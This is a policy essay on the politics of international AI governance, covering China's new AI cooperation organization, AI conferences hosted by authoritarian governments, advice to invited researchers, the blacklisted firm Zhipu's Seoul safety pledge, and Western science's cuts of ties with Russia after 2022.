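Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, with Guterres present (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. By 12 August, China counted 38 founding members, none of them from the G7 or the European Union.

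The 29 governments had signed before any foreign scientist spoke at the 2026 conference, so Western guests' speeches there can't have persuaded them. Earlier conferences might have made Shanghai a more plausible home for the organization, but Xi's promise of 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries probably mattered more. Guterres gave the organization far more respectability than any scientist could. He called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, and Xinhua quoted him.

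Anna Sytnik's column *Интеллектуальное большинство*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the terms of the agreement. Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. The organization deals only with civilian AI. The agreement doesn't limit how much of the organization's money can come from a single donor, and it doesn't create a permanent independent body of scientific advisers, although the organization intends to help align technical standards. Sytnik, who belongs to a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, asks whether the organization will give poorer countries real technological power or just widen China's influence.

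WAICO is still being set up. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, the Russian business site Klerk.ru reported. Iran joined in August and has already sent officials to a meeting in Beijing, which Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organization's first summit. One of them proposed a department for AI ethics, and another accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a strike that killed 168 students.

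Graylin thinks China wants the organization to set standards before the United Nations agrees on anything binding, but that the organization's actual program of training and access to computing closely matches a fund the United Nations has proposed. He therefore recommends "engagement rather than boycott", for example observer status or help with standards for testing models. He also gives the counterargument that China's safety agenda centers on political content, so cooperation could legitimize content rules that democracies oppose. The risk is real, because Chinese test requirements already count a refusal to discuss forbidden politics as a safety result. A foreign expert who helps with a test for biological misuse should therefore insist that the organization publish that test separately from any test of political content.

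Joining such work would be a bigger step than giving a half-hour talk in Shanghai, because a speaker is responsible only for what she says. An adviser to a new organization helps give it the expertise it lacks, and other governments may adopt its standards because she worked on them.

### Riyadh, Dubai and Moscow

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority runs the Global AI Summit in Riyadh under the patronage of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The second summit opened in September 2022, five weeks after a Saudi appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for posts on Twitter. Courts later cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. The 2024 summit produced a Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic world. As in Shanghai, the host used an event with international guests to publish a governance text aimed at countries other than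 theirs.

AI has been a main subject of the World Governments Summit, a yearly gathering of ministers and executives in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates. In February 2024 Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke there in person, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested by video that the country could serve as a "regulatory sandbox" where the world tried out rules for AI. Altman's suggestion endorsed the host country more strongly than anything in the published accounts of Hinton's or Bengio's visits to Shanghai, because it recommended the Emirates as a place to develop rules for everyone. He also had a commercial interest, because four months earlier OpenAI had announced a partnership with G42, an Emirati company whose own record needs checking. When Altman spoke, Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights campaigner, had been in prison for almost seven years.

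Russia's government has used an AI conference to promote its plans even with few Western guests. The state-controlled bank Sberbank has organized the AI Journey conference in Moscow since 2019. The United States put the bank on its SDN List in April 2022, so Americans cannot deal with it, and most prominent Western researchers would not want to. Vladimir Putin has continued to speak there. In November 2023 he complained that Western AI models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and promised a new national strategy. In December 2024 he used the conference to announce an AI alliance with partners from the BRICS countries and elsewhere.

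Without Western scientists, Putin can therefore still speak, make an announcement and get coverage at home. He lacks a respected outsider whose presence might persuade skeptical foreigners, which is probably the most a Western scientist could add to such an event. Her absence won't stop a conference whose main audience is in Russia or friendly countries.

### What hosting does for a reputation

Researchers have studied sports events much more than conferences. People who call such events "sportswashing" assume that a successful tournament improves foreigners' opinion of the host government.

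Hosting the Olympics in August 2008, however, does not seem to have greatly improved China's image. A BBC World Service poll of more than 13,000 people in 21 countries that winter found that positive views of China had fallen six points in a year, to 39 percent. The pollsters concluded that a successful Olympics had not been enough to offset people's other concerns. Comparing the two years' polls can't isolate the effect of the Games, because the same year included unrest in Tibet and a scandal over poisoned baby milk, and opinion might have fallen further if China hadn't hosted. But if hosting had greatly improved China's image, some sign of it should have appeared in the poll.

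The evidence on trade is more favorable to hosts than the evidence on opinion. In *The Olympic Effect* (2011), Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel compared exports between pairs of countries over several decades, adjusting for distance, the size of their economies and other influences. Countries that had hosted the Olympics exported over 20 percent more than the model predicted, and countries that had bid and lost exceeded the prediction by about as much. Rose and Spiegel concluded that a country signals it is opening up to trade by bidding, and that hosting adds little to that signal.

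Wolfgang Maennig and Felix Richter objected in 2012 that hosts such as the United States, Japan and Germany differ from most other countries in ways the original model did not capture. When they compared hosts with similar countries, the effect disappeared. Their result is safer to rely on, because few countries have hosted the Games and most of those were already rich exporters.

Hosting can also hurt people whom the guests never see. Adam Scharpf, Christian Gläßel and Pearce Edwards (2023) studied detailed records of repression by Argentina's military government around the 1978 football World Cup. They found that the government mostly held back during the tournament but had violently cleared the streets beforehand, particularly near hotels reserved for foreign journalists. Violence rose again in those places after the journalists left. The government's wish to look good to visitors had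 made some Argentines less safe, and visitors who judged Argentina by what they saw would have been badly misled.

Hosting an international event sometimes brings scrutiny that pushes a government to change its policies. Hosting the 2022 World Cup brought Qatar years of reporting on the deaths and mistreatment of migrant workers. Under that pressure, the government in 2020 ended the rule that workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs, though campaigners said employers often still found ways to stop them.

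An expert conference should affect mass opinion of its host much less than a World Cup does, because a World Cup reaches a large part of humanity and creates strong feelings, while few people outside the field watch a panel on AI governance. But those who do watch include officials who may buy a model or choose a partner for safety tests. A computer scientist who speaks at the conference might seem to be vouching for the host's AI, whereas a footballer's presence at a World Cup is no evidence of the host's skill at football administration. A conference could therefore be more persuasive to a small audience, even if that audience is too small for an opinion poll to pick up the effect. A few days of extra policing around a convention center are also a much smaller danger than what happened in Buenos Aires.

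### Britain's invitation to China

Critics have objected just as strongly when a democracy was the host. In 2023 the British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The invitation would have been contentious in any year, but that September the press had reported the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. (He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case two years later.)

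Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak that she was deeply disturbed by the invitation to China and asked him to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control, that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep to what the summit agreed, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Sunak told critics in a speech a few days before the summit that there could be "no serious strategy" for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China had been right even though it was not easy. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had earlier said that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology.

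The published list of participants included the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI. The academy was the most awkward participant for anyone worried about military ties, because the United States had added the academy's Institute of Computing Technology to the Entity List the previous December. The public debate was almost entirely about China as a country, and hardly about which Chinese organizations should attend.

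Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry* reported that Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who led China's delegation, took the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. That appearance had some value for Beijing. In exchange, China signed a declaration that Britain had drafted, on a subject Britain had chosen. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with companies on testing new models before release. Sunak therefore did some of what Truss wanted by keeping the more practical work among allies.

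Truss's point about China keeping its word was weaker than it looked, because the declaration contained almost no commitments that a government could break. That is a reason to doubt that the summit achieved much, but a poor reason to exclude one signatory. She was right that Beijing uses AI for state control, but the government could accept that and still want China's signature on a text about catastrophic risk. Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit, China signed the final declaration, while Britain and the United States refused.

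A host can limit the standing it confers far more easily than a guest can. Britain decided what the text was about, who spoke when and which sessions China could attend, while a British scientist who goes to Shanghai decides only what she says.

### What an invited speaker can do

Refusing an invitation to speak works best when the refusal is public and tied to something the host can change. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, after it opened a laboratory with an arms company. They said they would not visit KAIST or host anyone from it until its president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that assurance and they called off the boycott. KAIST denied that it had ever planned such weapons, so the promise may have changed little, but the researchers got a public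 commitment within days.

Refusing an invitation is less effective when the host has other guests. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, the heads of JPMorgan, Uber, Google's cloud business and the International Monetary Fund withdrew from an investment conference in Riyadh. This embarrassed the Saudis worldwide, but the conference went ahead and they announced deals worth more than $50 billion. Many Western financiers were back the next year. Those who withdrew did at least show Khashoggi's friends that someone cared about his death, and they avoided posing with the crown prince that month.

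A speaker who wants the discussion without the ceremony can accept only a side session. Dawn Song of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment spoke at Concordia AI's forum during the 2024 Shanghai conference, on subjects such as international standards and attacks on safety measures. Concordia AI posted recordings, so anyone can check what they said. The host still had a role, as a Shanghai city official opened the forum and referred to both Xi's governance initiative and the Bletchley Declaration. But the speakers had more time for technical detail than on a main stage, and a smaller room is a better place to disagree.

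Some meetings held alongside the conference are closed. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes one that the China AI Safety and Development Association organized during the 2026 conference. Closed meetings give the host fewer pictures, but the host can still advertise that they took place, as the university's news item shows.

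A guest who wants to set conditions for speaking has more control if she settles them before she accepts, while the host still wants something from her. In the summer of 1995, China was about to host a United Nations conference on women and was holding Harry Wu, an American citizen who had exposed abuses in its labor camps. The White House would not say whether Hillary Clinton would attend. On 24 August a Chinese court convicted Wu of spying and expelled him, and the next day the White House announced that she would go. American officials denied that there was a deal. Few scientists have that much leverage, but one famous enough to speak on the main stage could ask a host to give an excluded colleague a visa or publish a set of test results.

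A speaker can also set more modest conditions to protect her own words. She can ask to see any declaration before she travels, though a host may still try to add one late. At China's first World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in 2014, organizers slipped a draft declaration under guests' hotel doors the night before the closing session. It asked them to respect every country's "internet sovereignty", Beijing's phrase for a government's right to control the internet at home. Some guests objected, and the organizers dropped it. A speaker can also refuse the group photograph and publish her own text in English and Chinese on the day. She should also read the conference theme carefully. In Wuzhen in 2017, Tim Cook of Apple said his company shared the event's vision of openness and shared benefits. Months earlier, Apple had removed from its Chinese app store many of the apps people used to get around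 censorship. Critics at home attacked him for it.

Raising human rights on stage is the boldest choice. Clinton did so in Beijing in September 1995, when she condemned forced abortion and criticized the treatment of women's groups that had tried to attend, without naming China. The speech became famous abroad, but Chinese broadcasters did not carry it. In Wuzhen in 2015, Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales told a panel that better machine translation would make it impossible for governments to control what their people knew. China blocked Wikipedia in every language in 2019, though it might well have done so without his remarks. Both speakers went home safely, but a local moderator or fellow panelist may have to answer for a guest's remarks after she has left. A guest with family or dual citizenship in the host country also takes a serious risk herself, as al-Shehab's case suggests.

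It also matters who organizes the conference. At the 2022 United Nations climate conference in Egypt, an Egyptian member of parliament shouted at Sanaa Seif as she spoke about her imprisoned brother, the writer Alaa Abd el-Fattah. United Nations guards led the politician out. At a conference run by the host government, the guards would have answered to that government. Abd el-Fattah stayed in prison until a presidential pardon in September 2025, so the publicity did not free him quickly, if it helped at all.

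Most AI safety researchers invited to Shanghai should by default give a technical talk in a side session and publish the text the same day. The main stage is worth accepting if the speaker has a request for Chinese developers that she could not make as effectively elsewhere, as Bengio did when he asked for mandatory verification. She should decline an event held to launch a government document she has not read. She should criticize repression in her talk if she has checked that no local colleague will suffer for it. Otherwise she can publish the criticism at home under her own name before she leaves, and the host can decide whether to withdraw the invitation.

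## Admitting blacklisted firms to safety commitments

Unlike a scientist who attends a conference, a company that signs a safety pledge stays on a public list for years, and the organizers may have to decide what to do if its reputation changes. Britain and South Korea faced this question over Zhipu, the Beijing developer whose chief executive had signed the IDAIS statement on red lines in March 2024.

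### From Seoul to the Entity List

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measured the dangers of its most advanced models, what level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists only one Chinese signatory, Zhipu, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi.

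Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Zhipu's signature was therefore valuable to the hosts, who could announce that both of the world's leading AI powers had taken part. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the commitments would "ensure" that the leading companies were transparent and accountable, but they could not, because they were voluntary and came with no inspections or penalties. A reader who trusted the press release might still have taken a signature as an endorsement of the company.

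On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List. Its one-sentence explanation in the Federal Register was that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Commerce did not name a contract, product or military customer, and it made no claim about surveillance or how carefully Zhipu tests its models.

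Zhipu had already responded the day before. Its statement, which Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* prints in Chinese and English, calls the decision baseless. The company said it owned all the core technology it needed, so the listing would not materially affect its business, and it promised to keep to "the highest safety standards". It did not say whether it had worked for the military. (Geopolitechs also reported that Zhipu had received a stricter designation that covers many foreign-made goods, but the official entry contains no such designation.)

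Zhipu remained among the Seoul signatories after the US listing, although MLex expected in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) that the listing would damage the company's work with foreigners. On 7 February, three weeks after the listing, Britain added new names to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The page's record of changes shows only additions. Neither host seems to have explained publicly why Zhipu stayed. The commitments have no procedure for removing a signatory, so the hosts would have had to create one.

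### What Zhipu did with its signature

Zhipu apparently made little use of its Seoul pledge to defend itself, though critics of engagement would expect a blacklisted company to do so. Its denial in January 2025 did not mention Seoul, whereas the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US Commerce Department listed two months later, cited its international safety dialogues.

Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 (CGTN, 2026). In the summary it gave investors beforehand, it discussed the Entity List and said it had not relied on anything that US export rules cover, but it did not mention the Seoul pledge. When it described its ethics rules to shareholders that March, it cited Chinese regulations and an international certificate for managing AI systems, and again left out the pledge.

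The pledge might have helped Zhipu most in selling models abroad, but those sales were still small. In the first half of 2025, it earned about 18 million yuan ($2.5 million), or 9 percent of its revenue, from installing models for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. In June 2025 OpenAI, a competitor and fellow signatory, complained about Zhipu's Chinese state backing and accused it of trying to lock Chinese systems into emerging markets before Western companies got there.

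On the public evidence, the hosts of the Seoul summit got more publicity from Zhipu's signature than Zhipu did, though Zhipu's salespeople may have mentioned the summit in meetings that left no public record.

### Who published a framework

Zhipu missed the deadline. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks. In 2025 the list covered twelve companies, ten of which were among the original 16 signatories. It included G42 but not Zhipu, TII or the French developer Mistral.

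| Signatory | Framework before the Paris summit | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (United States) | Yes, on 3 February 2025 | Covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons; Meta would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk |
| Mistral (France) | No | – |
| G42 (UAE) | Yes, in February 2025 | Covers biological weapons and cyberattacks; G42 would pause development if it could not secure a model well enough |
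| TII (UAE) | No | – |
| Zhipu (China) | No | – |

G42 has the best-documented surveillance ties of the three companies from outside the West, and it was the only one to deliver its framework on time. It said that METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, had contributed to the framework. G42 also wanted American chips, which gave it a good reason to look responsible in Washington. One gap in the framework is that G42 can presume a model is safe if it scores worse on public tests than another company's model already shown to be below the danger level. The framework also sets no limits on surveillance, so G42 could sell the police a system for tracking people without breaking its promises.

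By March 2026, Zhipu had told shareholders that an ethics committee reviews its models before development and before release, and that it prohibits the use of its technology for lethal autonomous weapons or for surveillance that violates people's privacy. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, and Zhipu does have public-sector customers. Even if Zhipu enforces the ban strictly, the ban only limits what customers may do, whereas in Seoul Zhipu had promised to say how dangerous a model would have to be before Zhipu itself would stop.

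The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave Zhipu a failing grade for safety in July 2025, though no company it graded did better than a C+. Concordia AI found in 2026 that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported results from safety evaluations. These reports are useful to outsiders, but a company can report a result without saying which result would have made it hold the model back. The closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed the commitments. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework that included red lines for dangerous capabilities.

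Later summits did little to make the signatories keep their commitments. The French hosts focused on investment and wider use of AI, and companies that missed the Paris deadline faced no consequences. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies made new voluntary pledges to share data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. These pledges are worthwhile, but they do not address the severe risks discussed in Seoul or settle whether a blacklisted company should be able to sign a pledge about those risks. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027 and could take up the question.

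### The Chinese pledge and political content

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The first signatories included Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, the internet security company Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of ByteDance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology announced the pledge, and an industry alliance under the academy's parent ministry led the work on it. The United States had put Huawei and Qihoo 360 on its Entity List years earlier, and it added Zhipu a month after the company signed.

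Singer found the wording of the two sets of commitments so similar that he thought Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese version. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to be open about what the models can do, and to create internal bodies responsible for safety. The Chinese pledge gives more attention to data security and open-source models, but it lacks Seoul's central promise, that companies will set limits in advance and stop if they cannot stay below them. Singer suggested that Beijing wanted to encourage AI for economic growth and might have considered red lines too restrictive.

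Alex Colville of the China Media Project doubted that the two sides meant the same thing by "safety". The Chinese word in the pledge, *anquan*, means both safety and security. China's internet regulator used the same word in standards for generative AI that it issued in March 2025, and ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to them. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions that present human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratization as a threat to national unity.

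Colville then asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programs and instead said that the Chinese government was working hard to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, but added government-sponsored ones and praised appreciation of Uyghur culture within the limits of national unity. When asked about democratization in Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan".

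This was a small, informal test. Colville reported two questions and did not compare the answers with those of Western models, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. The test also can't show what the signatories meant by their pledge, because every Chinese company that offers a public chatbot has to meet the regulator's standards, whether or not it has signed anything.

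Zhipu's statements to its shareholders support Colville's argument better than his test does. In its account of ethics and safety, Zhipu says it screens content with a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, gives mainstream media extra weight in its training data, and designs its data-labeling rules to fit core socialist values. The same account covers its efforts to stop people using its models for terrorism and cyberattacks, so the company evidently treats all of this as one subject.

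Singer and Colville can both be right, because Chinese and Western companies use similar language about catastrophic risks, but Chinese companies also count political obedience as safety. As with the World AI Cooperation Organization's tests, organizers should ask for results on catastrophic risks separately from any results on political content. Excluding companies because they censor would be a poor alternative, since it would shut out every Chinese developer with a public chatbot.

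### Four admission rules

The organizers of a new pledge could again admit any developer of advanced models, as Britain and South Korea did, which would formally cover the most companies. Covering Zhipu matters because it lets anyone download its main models, so it cannot recall one that turns out to be dangerous. So far, though, the main gain from its signature is that outsiders can hold it to a promise it has not kept. A buyer also learns little from the signature. Ten of the 16 original signatories appeared on METR's list, so a buyer who assumed that every signatory had published a framework would have been wrong about six of them.

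Excluding companies on the Entity List would spare the hosts from appearing beside a firm that Washington links to the Chinese military. A more serious argument is that, if Commerce is right, some of Zhipu's most dangerous work may be military work that a voluntary pledge would probably not cover, so its signature would make the company look safer than it is. But under this rule Zhipu could still have signed in May 2024, eight months before it was listed, and G42 could sign today because Commerce has never listed it. The rule would also let American officials decide who may sign a pledge that other governments run, on evidence those governments may not have seen.

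Exclusion would sharply reduce coverage, since Huawei could not sign either, and it would not make the signature more informative about safety. Buyers might mistakenly assume that the remaining companies had passed some check beyond Washington not objecting to them, which would benefit G42.

A host could instead admit blacklisted companies and state that a signature is not an endorsement. The statement would be easy to make and would not reduce coverage. It would have usefully corrected Sunak's claim in 2024. But companies can leave a disclaimer out of their advertising, and people who see only the list of names will never read it. It would work better for the official list to show, beside each name, whether and when the company published its framework and which risks the framework covers. A signature would then become more valuable as the company met its commitments.

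Suspending a company on proof of abuse seems like the fairest rule because it judges what the company has done, but somebody has to decide what counts as abuse and as proof. The Commerce Department's sentence about Zhipu would not be enough, while a contract to supply the police with a system for tracking an ethnic group might be.

The United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary pledge for companies on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, has expelled thousands of companies for failing to report on their progress, which is easy to establish. It has been far more reluctant to remove companies over abuse. In 2008 campaigners asked it to act against PetroChina, whose state-owned parent was a major oil partner of Sudan's government during the killings in Darfur. The Compact declined to open a case, and PetroChina remained a member. A safety pledge with a rule for suspending companies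 over abuse could end up worse than one without it, because companies could present every decision not to suspend them as evidence that they had done nothing wrong. Each suspension would also leave the pledge covering fewer companies, unless the suspended company agreed to keep its promises.

A pledge about catastrophic risk should admit any developer and publish each company's record next to its name. It should suspend a company for abuse only when the abuse involves the models the pledge covers, such as when a company sells its language model to police for sorting detainees. Under these rules, the list would have shown Zhipu, TII and Mistral as overdue in February 2025, which anyone could have checked, and G42 as up to date.

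People the Emirati state has spied on may find that last entry hard to accept, and the organizers should not tell them that a framework on biological weapons addresses their complaint. The organizers can still keep G42's executives off the stage, and other governments can still refuse to buy the company's products.

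## Deciding when to cut ties: Russia after 2022

The organizers of a safety pledge can suspend one company and keep the rest. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western scientific organizations had to decide whether to stop dealing with nearly every Russian institution. Some decided within a day, and others took more than two years.

| Who acted | When | What they cut | What they left open |
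|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 25 February 2022 | Its program with Skoltech, a graduate university near Moscow | Students could finish their research |
| Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany | 25 February 2022 | Cooperation with Russian state institutions and companies, joint events and new projects (as a recommendation to members) | Personal contact |
| International Mathematical Union | 26 February 2022 | The world congress planned for St Petersburg that July | A free online congress for all mathematicians |
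| European Commission | 4 March and 8 April 2022 | Payments to Russian organizations, then the grants of public bodies | Fellowships for individual Russians |
| CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva | March 2022 to November 2024 | Cooperation with Russian institutes | Russians employed elsewhere, and one institute at Dubna |

MIT began helping to build Skoltech in 2011, at the Russian government's invitation and after consulting the State Department. In 2019 it extended the partnership for five years despite outside concerns about security and human rights, according to Times Higher Education's *MIT ends Skoltech partnership over Ukraine war*. In *Responding to the tragedy in Ukraine*, MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, gave the Russian government's invasion as the reason for ending the partnership. He praised Skoltech's researchers and did not accuse them of wrongdoing. The withdrawal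 later became a legal matter as well, because the US Treasury put Skoltech on its SDN List in August 2022.

The German organizations reasoned similarly. *Solidarity with partners in Ukraine* (2022), by the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany, called the invasion an attack on the values that make academic freedom possible. It also expressed deep regret about the damage to science, and solidarity with Russian scholars horrified by the war. A few days later, the president of the German Rectors' Conference urged researchers "not to cut ties" with Russian colleagues they knew, Science Business reported.

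The European Commission had more money at stake. When it suspended payments, 78 Russian organizations were taking part in 86 projects under its older research program, and 29 of those organizations had been awarded a total of €12.6 million (European Commission's *Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation* (2022)). In April, as evidence emerged that Russian troops had murdered civilians in occupied towns, the Commission went from suspending Russian public bodies' grants to terminating them. Individual Russians could still apply for fellowships, subject to a check against the sanctions list (Science Business' *EU commissioner announces new research sanctions for Russia* (2022)).

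Mathematicians ran the most obvious risk of lending the Russian government respectability, because Vladimir Putin was supposed to open their congress, according to India Education Diary's *Major international event in mathematics approaching in Helsinki* (2022). Some had already called for a boycott over Azat Miftakhov, a Moscow graduate student sentenced to six years in prison in 2021, but the International Mathematical Union had kept to its plan. After the invasion, the union moved the congress online, refused Russian state money and barred Russian officials from taking part, but still welcomed every mathematician, according to its *国际数学联盟关于2022国际数学家大会的最新声明* (2022). These changes denied Putin the occasion and did relatively little harm to Russian mathematicians.

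### Two letters from Russia

As the invasion began, Russian scientists and science journalists published an open letter that held Russia entirely responsible for the war. "Having unleashed the war, Russia has doomed itself to international isolation," they wrote (T-invariant, *Open letter of Russian scientists and science journalists against the war*, 2022). They expected to lose their foreign colleagues as a result. By 17 March, more than 7,000 people had signed, according to Wieckowska's *We demand peace for our countries* (2022).

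The Russian Union of Rectors took the opposite side on 4 March. In the machine translation in ICA Europe's *Support by the Russian Union of Rectors*, the university heads call it very important to support the army and the president, and describe instilling patriotism in the young as part of their main duty. The signatories ran leading universities, but also police institutes, farming academies and a seminary. On the same day, Putin signed a law that made spreading "false" information about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Scientists who kept quiet after that may have opposed the war, and rectors may have signed to keep their jobs.

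Rik van de Walle, the rector of Ghent University, did not believe that all the signatories meant what the letter said, but he still thought it had to lead to suspending cooperation with their institutions (Times Higher Education's *Russian rectors' union echoes Kremlin propaganda on Ukraine*). These views are consistent, because a rector speaks for a university whatever he privately thinks, and a university that has to issue war propaganda on demand is a poor partner even if everyone there is ashamed of it.

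The rectors' letter came too late to explain the decisions of MIT, the German organizations or the mathematicians, but it mattered more for later decisions. The European University Association suspended 12 Russian members whose heads had signed it, and later two more. It let its members decide on other contacts case by case, noting that many Russian academics had spoken out against the invasion at great personal risk.

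### CERN and the exception at Dubna

CERN made the same distinction but took much longer. Its council, made up of representatives of member governments, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022 and ruled out new collaborations. On 25 March it condemned the Russian institutes that had backed the invasion (CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022)). In December 2023 the council decided to let the cooperation agreement with Belarus expire on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024. Russian and Belarusian scientists could stay if they were affiliated with CERN through an employer outside those two countries (CERN 2023).

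Counts of the people affected differ, partly because many left before the deadline. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the war, several hundred of them through Dubna. In September 2024, CERN said around 500 people would lose access (Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024)). Shortly before the cut, Bluewin's *Nuclear research Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported fewer than 350 with a Russian affiliation, most of whom did not live in Geneva. About 90 had found jobs at European or American institutions and could stay.

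The exception is the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. It is an international organization with its own CERN agreement, and its members include the EU countries Bulgaria and Romania. But Russia pays more than 80 percent of JINR's budget, and 93 percent of its staff are Russian citizens. Putin visited in June 2024 to discuss technology and security. Later that month, a proposal to end the agreement failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed on CERN's council. Many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed it, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*.

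CERN's agreements renew automatically every five years unless one side gives notice, so the abstentions let the agreement with JINR continue until January 2030. CERN's spokesman called the remaining relations symbolic, but in November 2025 its database still listed 244 people from JINR, including family members, with access to the experimental sites. CERN has frozen new joint projects, and physicists told The Insider anonymously that it no longer accepts newcomers through JINR.

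The fullest case against the exception comes from Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment for France's national research center. In *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, Hryn'ova (2026) used JINR's own research plans to show its close ties to neighbors in Dubna, including the Raduga bureau, which designs cruise missiles that have hit Ukrainian cities. The plans listed Raduga as a participant in a computing project in 2016. In 2014 JINR reported testing detector parts both in CERN's beams and on Raduga's test stands, where a military representative supervised. She also found that at least 80 of JINR's 212 Russian partners are under sanctions. Ukraine has sanctioned 71 of these and the EU only 20, so the total depends heavily on which sanctions lists are counted.

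Hryn'ova concludes that JINR's cooperation made rapid improvements in Russian missiles possible, but her evidence does not establish this. It documents shared training, housing and computing, but no CERN technology inside a missile. JINR and Raduga started a joint housing project as recently as August 2021, but the records she cites of Raduga's part in JINR's computing and equipment tests are about ten years old. The evidence does show a close tie between JINR and Raduga that JINR's foreign partners should have asked about. Ukraine sanctioned JINR in August 2025.

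ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is an even larger exception. Russia was still a full partner in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group argued in January, in an article summarized by European Pravda, that CERN's example proves institutions could end such ties if they were willing to take political responsibility. The comparison is a little unfair, since Russia is a founding party to ITER and supplies parts of the machine, whereas at CERN it had an agreement that could expire.

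### Four reasons, and what the cuts achieved

Organizations that cut ties rarely said exactly what they hoped to achieve. They may have wanted to deny Russia material help, express condemnation, put pressure on its government, or protect their own reputations.

Cutting ties reduces scientific contact. In *Geo-political conflicts, economic sanctions and international knowledge flows* (2021), Teemu Makkonen and Timo Mitze estimated that after the milder sanctions of 2014, EU countries and Russia produced 15 to 70 percent fewer joint papers than they otherwise would have, depending on the comparison group and the field. Those sanctions mainly targeted banks, arms and oil technology, so researchers seem to have pulled back further than the law required.

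A drop in joint papers does not show that Russia's army is weaker, however. Hryn'ova cites estimates that Russia makes eight to ten times as many Kh-101 cruise missiles a year as it did in 2022. Those missiles depend on Western components and machine tools, which particle physicists do not supply. Nobody knows how many missiles Russia would have made if the scientific ties had continued, but the denial argument is convincing only for specific work, such as a detector or a computing network that a weapons bureau also uses.

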